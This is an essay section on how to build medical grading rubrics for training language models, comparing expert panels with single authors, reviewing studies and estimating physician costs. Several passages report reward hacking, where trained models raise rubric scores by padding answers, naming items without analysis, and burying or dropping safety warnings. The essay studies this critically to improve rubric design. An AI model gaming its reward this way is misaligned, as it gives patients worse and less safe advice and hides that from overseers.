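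### A model trained on radiologists' verdicts

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, dropped the disputed cases when they trained a model on the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria. The college's expert panels review the research on a clinical scenario, grade its quality and rate each possible scan on the same 1-to-9 scale that RAM panels use. The scale's three ranges are labeled "usually appropriate," "may be appropriate" and "usually not appropriate."

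The criteria cover 257 topics. Tziakouri and Menolascina took 30 of them and excluded cases without consensus, which left about 1,800 entries. Each entry paired a condition, a variant of it and a procedure with the panel's label and written justification. A language model condensed the justifications into short factual claims, and people checked these for omissions and invented content. The researchers used 70% of the entries for training and 30% for testing.

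Their model, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards, had to choose a label and give its reasoning. Besides a small reward for correct formatting, the main version received

$$R = c \times \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \text{sim}(e_i, m_j)$$

Here *c* is 1 if the model chose the panel's label and 0 otherwise. The *N* claims in the experts' justification are $e_1$ to $e_N$, and the model's sentences are $m_1$, $m_2$ and so on. The formula takes each expert claim's similarity to the model's closest matching sentence and averages these similarities. If the label is right and three expert claims have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.8. If the label is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the reasoning.

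The table reports macro F1, which averages the scores for the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. About 64% of the entries were "usually not appropriate," and a model that always gave that label would score about 26%.

| Model | Test entries | Four new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for label and format only | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Same reward, with research summaries to read | 45.6% | 40.5% |
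| Summaries and the reward above | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Summaries and a reward from a model grader | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Much larger model without this training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

The main version scored 18 percentage points higher than the simplest one. About 12 of those points came with the research summaries, and only 6 from the change in reward. On conditions outside the training set, the larger model did better without any of this training.

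The study shows that a small model can learn to predict a panel's verdicts fairly well, but not that the verdicts are good for patients, because the panels also supplied the test answers. The similarity measure can also miss errors of logic, as Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge. For example, it may rate a sentence that calls a scan safe in pregnancy as very similar to one that calls it unsafe.

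The disputed cases were left out of both training and testing, so nobody knows what the model does when radiologists disagree. It still has to pick a label, and will presumably justify that label as confidently as any other.

### Whether consensus makes rubrics bland

Excluding every disputed point can remove useful detail. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which promotes a rival procedure, argues that Delphi and similar methods lose the conditions attached to expert advice. For example, an expert might say "ibuprofen, unless you have had an ulcer, and only for a few days." A panel could reduce this to "consider pain relief," which is uncontroversial but not very helpful.

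Bland criteria also work poorly for training. Under the 80% rule in the Delphi example, the "keep moving" and "ibuprofen" answers both scored 1.00. When every answer to a question gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question under the usual training algorithm.

The minority on a panel is sometimes right. When the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most specialists were skeptical. A panel at the time would have rejected a criterion that rewarded recommending antibiotics, and might have penalized the recommendation instead. A model trained on that rubric would have learned to advise patients against the treatment that cures them.

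But a single author's list reflects only that author's views. If one physician in ten holds a sound minority view, nine out of ten single-author lists will omit it too, with no record that anyone held it. A panel can at least publish its votes, and a developer who sees that three of nine members strongly favored an item can look into their reasons.

One advantage of single authors is that a large benchmark has hundreds of them, so some lists will include views that a panel would vote down. But training may not use this variety well. Suppose one list in ten gives 5 points for recommending a particular stretch and the others ignore it. Recommending the stretch sometimes earns points and never loses any, so the model has a reason to recommend it to everyone. Hundreds of separate lists could therefore teach a model to put all their authors' favorite advice into one long answer.

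Panels can avoid some of the blandness by rating conditional statements. The version of D that requires asking about kidney disease and ulcers first is more useful than a general statement about "pain relief," and it might get more votes than the original D.

### Has anyone compared the two in training?

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on criteria chosen by a panel of physicians with the same model trained on one physician's criteria. The closest experiment used a panel of language models instead. For each of 5,166 questions, most of them medical, Zhu and colleagues had three models from different companies propose criteria independently. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria with the same meaning. The consensus list contained only the criteria that all three models had proposed. The researchers then trained separate copies of one small model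 on the consensus list and on each proposer's own list.

HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench, the second column averages six medical tests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Source of the criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 23.6 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
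| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 24.0 | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| All three agree | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |

Training on consensus criteria gave clearly better results on HealthBench-Hard, but it hardly changed the medical average and badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability by having a judge compare answers in pairs whenever all eight answers to a question received the same reward.

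The experiment is only modest evidence for human panels. Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the gain may come from the fourth model's corrections rather than from agreement. The three models never discussed anything or rated each other's ideas. They were probably also trained on much of the same text, so they may share more blind spots than three physicians would.

*ClinAlign* (2026) found that models trained on rubrics edited by physicians did better than models trained on automatically generated ones, and credits the edits with removing ambiguity and correcting badly specified criteria. Rubrics built from general principles that the team drew from the physicians' work did about as well on the same 7,034 questions. This is encouraging for shared criteria, although it shows the value of expert review and not of a panel.

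A direct comparison would be simple to design. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one with each kind of list, using the same questions and grader, then ask physicians who had seen neither list which model's answers they preferred. Judging the answers by either list would favor the model trained on it.

### What training does with a gap in the list

Training can raise a model's rubric score while making its answers worse, so it is important to judge answers without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate grader, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

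On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% concerned avoiding something.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern using HealthBench's shared criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. After a small model was trained on other medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the shared criteria for that conversation.

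Before training the model, the researchers also tested what the rewards would encourage. They edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding a needless and risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it.

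The back pain rubric has the same weakness. Suppose the panel accepts A, B and C, worth 22 points together, and six minor tips worth 3 points each, for a total of 40. An answer that covers A, B and C but gives no tips scores 22/40, or 0.55. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs scores 31/40, or 0.78. Training would favor the second answer, although every panelist might consider it unsafe.

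Panelists are unlikely to notice this, because they rate one item at a time and probably imagine a sensible colleague's answer. A colleague wouldn't bury emergency advice under a page of tips, so it may not occur to anyone to forbid it. One of the HealthBench physicians' criteria for the fever conversation does cover this fault, but no panel can list every way an answer might go wrong.

Grouping criteria helps somewhat. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting the same criteria into groups that earned points only if the answer met every criterion in the group raised the score on the shared criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. If the back pain rubric gave points for A and B only when an answer met both, the answer without warning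 signs would drop to 23/40, or 0.58, and would still score higher than the safer one. A developer could use RAM's necessity ratings to decide which criteria to group, but the minor tips would also need fewer points.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a different remedy, leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This may reduce gaming of the existing criteria, but it doesn't add any that the panel missed.

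To find new faults, the panel has to read what the trained model writes. Abdoli and colleagues already have experts write penalties only after reading a model's answer, when they can see what went wrong. A developer could pause training, show panelists old and new answers without the rubric or any labels, and have them vote on penalties for any new faults. This should happen early, because in a repeat of the experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the shared criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

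## What a panel costs compared with a single author

Physicians spend time rewording criteria, voting on them again and reading a trained model's answers. Their time is the main resource a rubric requires, whether one physician writes it or a panel approves it.

### What single authors cost

*ClinConsensus* reports the hours spent on rubrics written by one physician and reviewed by another. The first physician took about 8 hours to write an easy case with its 30 criteria, 12 hours for a medium one and 16 for a hard one. The second spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing each case. Across the 2,500 cases, that adds up to 29,600 hours of writing and 5,000 to 10,000 hours of review, or about half an hour for each of the 75,000 criteria. That includes time spent writing the case itself, so writing a criterion for an existing question should take less.

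The work cost about RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 640 a case and RMB 21 a criterion. The developers give the total only as an order of magnitude because their contracts are confidential. That total implies average pay of RMB 40 to 46 an hour, or about $6 at seven yuan to the dollar. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that experts on a Delphi panel may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a developer outside China, the hours worked are therefore a better guide than the total in RMB. The examples below assume pay of $200 an hour, so half an hour's work on a criterion costs $100.

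### What a panel costs before and after it rates

Much of the work for a panel comes before anyone rates an item. Fitch and colleagues estimate that a literature review for RAM takes at least six months of work if nobody has done one before. Panelists need 5 to 10 hours to read the summary, get four to six weeks to return their first ratings, and then meet for a day or two. The organizers pay for hotels, meals and, if they can, travel.

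Suppose nine panelists rate 200 items, about the shortest list that Fitch and colleagues mention. Together they would spend 45 to 90 hours reading and 9 to 12 hours on the first ratings, which they do at home. The meeting, which includes the second ratings, would take another 72 to 144 hours if it lasts one or two eight-hour days. The total is 126 to 246 hours. A literature review that takes six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, several times as long as the panel.

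A developer can avoid much of this expense by starting from a recent guideline and its review. Fitch and colleagues advise new panels to ask earlier ones for their documents, although an old review may save little if the field has changed since.

Guideline panels also get a good deal of labor for free. In the United States, RAM panelists have often received a small honorarium, and in several European countries they have willingly taken part without one. A company using its rubric to train a commercial product probably can't expect experts to work on those terms.

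A Delphi by mail or online avoids the cost of a meeting, but three rounds typically take three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Large exercises can take far longer. For a study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. A rubric panel would be much smaller and could work while single authors were still writing, so three months of panel work need not delay the whole project.

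### A simple cost model

The cost of the ratings themselves is easy to estimate. If *n* panelists rate *m* criteria in *r* rounds, and each rating takes *t* hours, the total time is

$$T = F + n\,r\,m\,t$$

where *F* is the fixed cost of reviewing the evidence, reading it, meeting and organizing the panel. With nine panelists, two rounds and 30 seconds a rating, each criterion takes nine minutes of physicians' time. Thirty seconds is a little slower than the pace of practiced RAM panelists, who need 18 to 24 seconds.

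The table leaves out the fixed cost. It compares all the criteria in HealthBench with its 34 shared ones.

| | All 48,562 criteria | 34 shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Nine raters, two rounds | 7,284 hours ($1.46 million) | 5.1 hours ($1,020) |
| Nine raters, one round | 3,642 hours ($728,000) | 2.6 hours ($510) |
| Three raters, one round | 1,214 hours ($243,000) | 51 minutes ($170) |

The largest figure is more manageable than it seems. Nine minutes is about 30% of the half hour that each *ClinConsensus* criterion took to write and review. HealthBench's 262 physicians worked on it over 11 months. If they had divided the ratings so that nine of them rated every criterion twice, each physician would have spent about 28 hours rating.

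But 30 seconds is too short if a criterion belongs to a single conversation, because the rater has to read the conversation first. At a minute per conversation, reading all 5,000 in both rounds would add 1,500 hours. If nine physicians discuss a criterion for two minutes, that takes 18 minutes of their combined time, twice as much as all their ratings of it. Discussing every HealthBench criterion for two minutes would take more than 14,500 hours of physicians' time, so a panel with a long list has time to discuss only the disputed items.

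When the list of criteria is short, the fixed work of running a panel takes far more time than the rating. Cutting the panel for the 34 shared criteria from nine raters and two rounds to three raters and one round would save about four hours of rating, which is little compared with the time needed to prepare the evidence. Using three raters, as NOHARM did, is sensible for thousands of items, but for a few dozen it saves too little time to justify the smaller panel.

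### When a panel is worth the money

A panel pays for itself if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the panel does. Suppose a criterion applies to *q* questions. Let *d* be the chance that the panel corrects a mistake the author would have made, *L* the loss from that mistake on each question, and *C* the panel's cost per criterion. The panel is worth paying for when

$$q\,d\,L > C$$

With nine minutes of rating, *C* is $30. A developer who spends $100 on a criterion presumably values a good one at $100 or more, so $100 is a reasonable starting value for *L*. The majority-vote calculation gives a rough estimate of *d*. Replacing one author with nine voters raised the chance of following the profession's majority by 10 percentage points when 90% of experts wanted the criterion, by 20 points when 70% did, and by 13 points when 60% did. These gains count as corrections only if the majority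 is right.

| Criterion | *q* | *d* | *L* | Expected benefit | Worth $30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tip for one question | 1 | 10% | $100 | $10 | no |
| Disputed tip for one question | 1 | 20% | $100 | $20 | no |
| Disputed tip for two questions | 2 | 20% | $100 | $40 | yes |
| Ordinary tip for 100 questions | 100 | 10% | $100 | $1,000 | yes |
| Drug dose for one question | 1 | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | yes |

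In this example, disagreement alone justifies a panel only if the criterion applies to at least two questions. Danger can justify a panel even for a single question. These values are invented, and a developer who estimated the loss from an ordinary mistake at $400 would use a panel for every row.

The fixed costs of reading and meeting raise the break-even point. If nine panelists each spent five hours reading and eight in a meeting, a panel on the 34 shared criteria would take about 120 hours and cost $24,000, or roughly $700 a criterion. With a *d* of 10% and an *L* of $100, each criterion would have to apply to about 70 questions to recover its cost. Shared criteria in a large benchmark could easily apply to that many.

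In the back pain rubric, criterion A, on warning signs, most clearly deserves a panel because the same advice matters in many conversations and leaving it out can be dangerous. Criterion D, which recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first, also deserves one because physicians dispute it, it can harm some people, and similar advice comes up with every sort of pain. A single author can write the criteria for minor tips.

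### Panels that meet online

The simplest saving is to eliminate travel by running the panel online. Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, reviewed 12 studies that ran RAM entirely online. Among the studies that reported them, the median figures were 42 people in the first round, 48 items and a duration of 12 weeks. Under the cost model, two rounds of that size would take about 34 hours of rating in total, so an online panel can include many more members than one that meets in person.

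Many of these studies also saved effort by leaving out parts of the method. Only five of the 12 carried out all of RAM's steps. Five reported no feedback between ratings, and only six described a discussion. These discussions were usually anonymous, and panelists could join when it suited them. Panelists in one study said they would have liked more time to exchange ideas on a conference call.

Working at a distance probably does no harm in itself, judging by the mail panels that Washington and colleagues tested. But a panel with no feedback or discussion is only a survey, and no one would learn from the votes that half the panelists had a different patient in mind. A short video call about the disputed items would keep much of the benefit of a meeting without the travel costs.

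### A panel for shared criteria and single authors for the rest

A developer can also save money by giving a panel only the criteria that recur. In *ClinConsensus*, about 42% of criteria appear in only one case, and about 60% appear in 20 or fewer of the 2,500 cases. If these percentages refer to all 75,000 entries, the remaining 40%, or 30,000 entries, contain at most about 1,400 different criteria, because each of those appears in at least 21 cases.

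Nine panelists could rate 1,400 criteria twice in about 210 hours. That is less than 1% of the time physicians spent writing and reviewing the benchmark, and it would give 40% of the entries a panel's approval. This seems a very good use of time, although nobody has shown that a model trained on a mixture of panel-approved and other entries gives better advice.

Combining a panel's shared criteria with criteria from individual authors requires a rule for conflicts. Suppose the panel rejects D as a shared criterion, but 100 authors add it to their own questions. Training would then reward the advice anyway. The developer could let authors add a rejected criterion only if they give a reason specific to the person asking, such as a drug that has already worked for that person. Searching the finished rubrics for similar wording would show whether authors were ignoring the rule.

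### A second reader who passes on disputes

For criteria that apply to only one question, a second physician can check the author's list and send only the disputed items to a panel. In *ClinConsensus*, review added between a sixth and a third to the writing time, which gives an idea of how long such checking might take. A case with problems usually went back to its author, for up to three revisions in most of the project, and the developers discarded it if it still failed.

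A second reader who spent 30 seconds on each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need about 405 hours. If the reader disputed 20% of them and nine panelists rated those twice at the same pace, the panel would need another 1,457 hours. The total of about 1,860 hours is roughly a quarter of the time the panel would need to rate every criterion twice. The saving depends heavily on the assumed 20%, which a developer could replace with the dispute rate in a first batch.

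In this design, the panel never sees the criteria that both readers accept, so it can't correct mistakes they share. Two physicians can easily share a preference that most of their profession would reject. Criteria on dangerous matters, such as doses and advice to delay care, should therefore go to the panel even when both readers accept them. Sending the panel a random sample of undisputed criteria as well would show how often two readers miss something.

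The second reader may also fail to notice something the author left out. The reader could write down three or four essential points before opening the author's list, which would take a minute or two per question. Any of those points missing from the list would count as a dispute.

### Reusing criteria across questions

*Health-SCORE* goes further and replaces the separate rubrics with its 29 general criteria. For each question, a language model rates every criterion's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a fixed cutoff. It keeps 11.5 on average, about the same as the 10.5 that physicians had written for each conversation. When the researchers used all 29 criteria for every question, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.05 on the physicians' original rubrics, compared with 0.34 when the language model selected the criteria.

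Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the physicians' criteria for individual conversations, and their answers were somewhat shorter. The advantage over cheaper methods was smaller. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.32 when trained on criteria that a language model had invented for each question. The gain of about two points over invented criteria is useful, but it doesn't prove that the summarized criteria preserved the physicians' judgment.

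Two experts checked the grouping over several weeks, and the researchers contrast this with the far larger effort behind HealthBench. This comparison understates the effort the method requires, because the 29 criteria summarize work that HealthBench's physicians had already done and cover only one of its seven themes. A developer in a new field would have to pay for the original criteria first, and the savings would come later, from using the summarized list for thousands of new questions.

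The selector also makes mistakes, matching the physicians' choice of relevant criteria 83% of the time. If that figure covers all 29 decisions, it gets about five wrong per question. An error could add a pointless criterion or remove a warning, and both affect the reward equally because every criterion has the same weight in training.

Some of the 29 criteria would benefit from a panel's review. One requires, without conditions, that the answer "should provide a combination therapy." As a general rule, this would reward prescribing two drugs where one would do, though it may have been right for the conversations it came from. Nine physicians could rate all 29 criteria twice in under four and a half hours, and at least one of them would presumably object to this criterion.

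### Panels made of language models

The cheapest panel uses language models instead of people. Lorenz and Fritz built panels of five simulated experts, each with a professional background such as malware analysis or security compliance. Each expert gave an estimate with reasons, another model summarized the answers without names, and the experts then revised their estimates. Such a panel can repeat the exercise whenever the evidence or a question changes.

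A simulated panel's average can be close to a human panel's. In one study, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely someone was to develop malware successfully with help from AI models of different abilities. A panel of GPT-5.1 personas differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panel was therefore at least 11.6 points away from the second human panel. These panels estimated probabilities, whereas a rubric panel judges how important criteria are.

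The simulated experts differed too little from one another. In another cybersecurity study, different personas running on the same model were only 2.4 points apart in the first round, and feedback reduced the gap to 0.5. Two different models running the same persona were still 4.4 points apart after feedback. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to a single opinion than to the opinions of five experts.

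In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to repeat a Delphi in which 24 experts had rated 180 statements about the future of AI in pathology. The experts had reached consensus on 141 statements but not on the other 39. In mid-2024, each model rated every statement five times, at three settings for randomness. A model's repeated answers agreed with one another on 33 to 39 of those 39 statements, depending on the model and setting. The models' median rating equaled the experts' on fewer than half of the statements.

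Five answers from one model are a poor substitute for a panel, so some of this false agreement was predictable. But a similar problem appeared when agents imitated human variety more closely. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. After discussion, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus did not indicate that they were right.

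Models also match experts best when the experts already agree, which is when a panel is least necessary. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models on 81 questions that breast cancer specialists had voted on at a 2025 conference in the St. Gallen series. The models chose the specialists' most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, compared with 30% expected by chance. Agreement was 75% to 100% when the specialists were nearly unanimous and below 50% when their consensus was weak.

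For 40 of the questions, at most two models matched the specialists. One of the researchers, an oncologist, reviewed those questions and found gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning in 18, defensible alternatives in 14 and useful insights in eight. Arguments the specialists had underrated are worth showing to a panel, but the models were wrong too often to be given votes.

In the pathology study, a simulated panel would have been a very poor way to decide which criteria need a human panel. No combination of model and setting flagged more than three of the 39 disputed statements as lacking consensus, so agreement between models is not a good reason to skip the physicians. Criteria on which different models disagree are still worth sending to physicians. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using this disagreement as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one simulated panel.

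Using language models to speed up a human panel's evidence review could save far more money than removing a few raters, because the review is the largest fixed cost in RAM. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* proposes that AI help synthesize the material while a small group of senior experts interprets it. Shrinking the panel as well would be a mistake if it left fewer than about six members, because Murphy and colleagues found that reliability falls quickly below that number.

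Simulated panelists can also test the wording. On a question about ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their simulated panels' estimates were far below the human experts'. The written reasons showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had averaged over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing, although the question was only about ransoms that were paid. Clearer wording closed most of the gap. A developer could likewise give every candidate criterion to a few different models and check their reasons for signs that they had imagined different patients. Fixing a misunderstanding this way would save nine physicians from having to discuss it.
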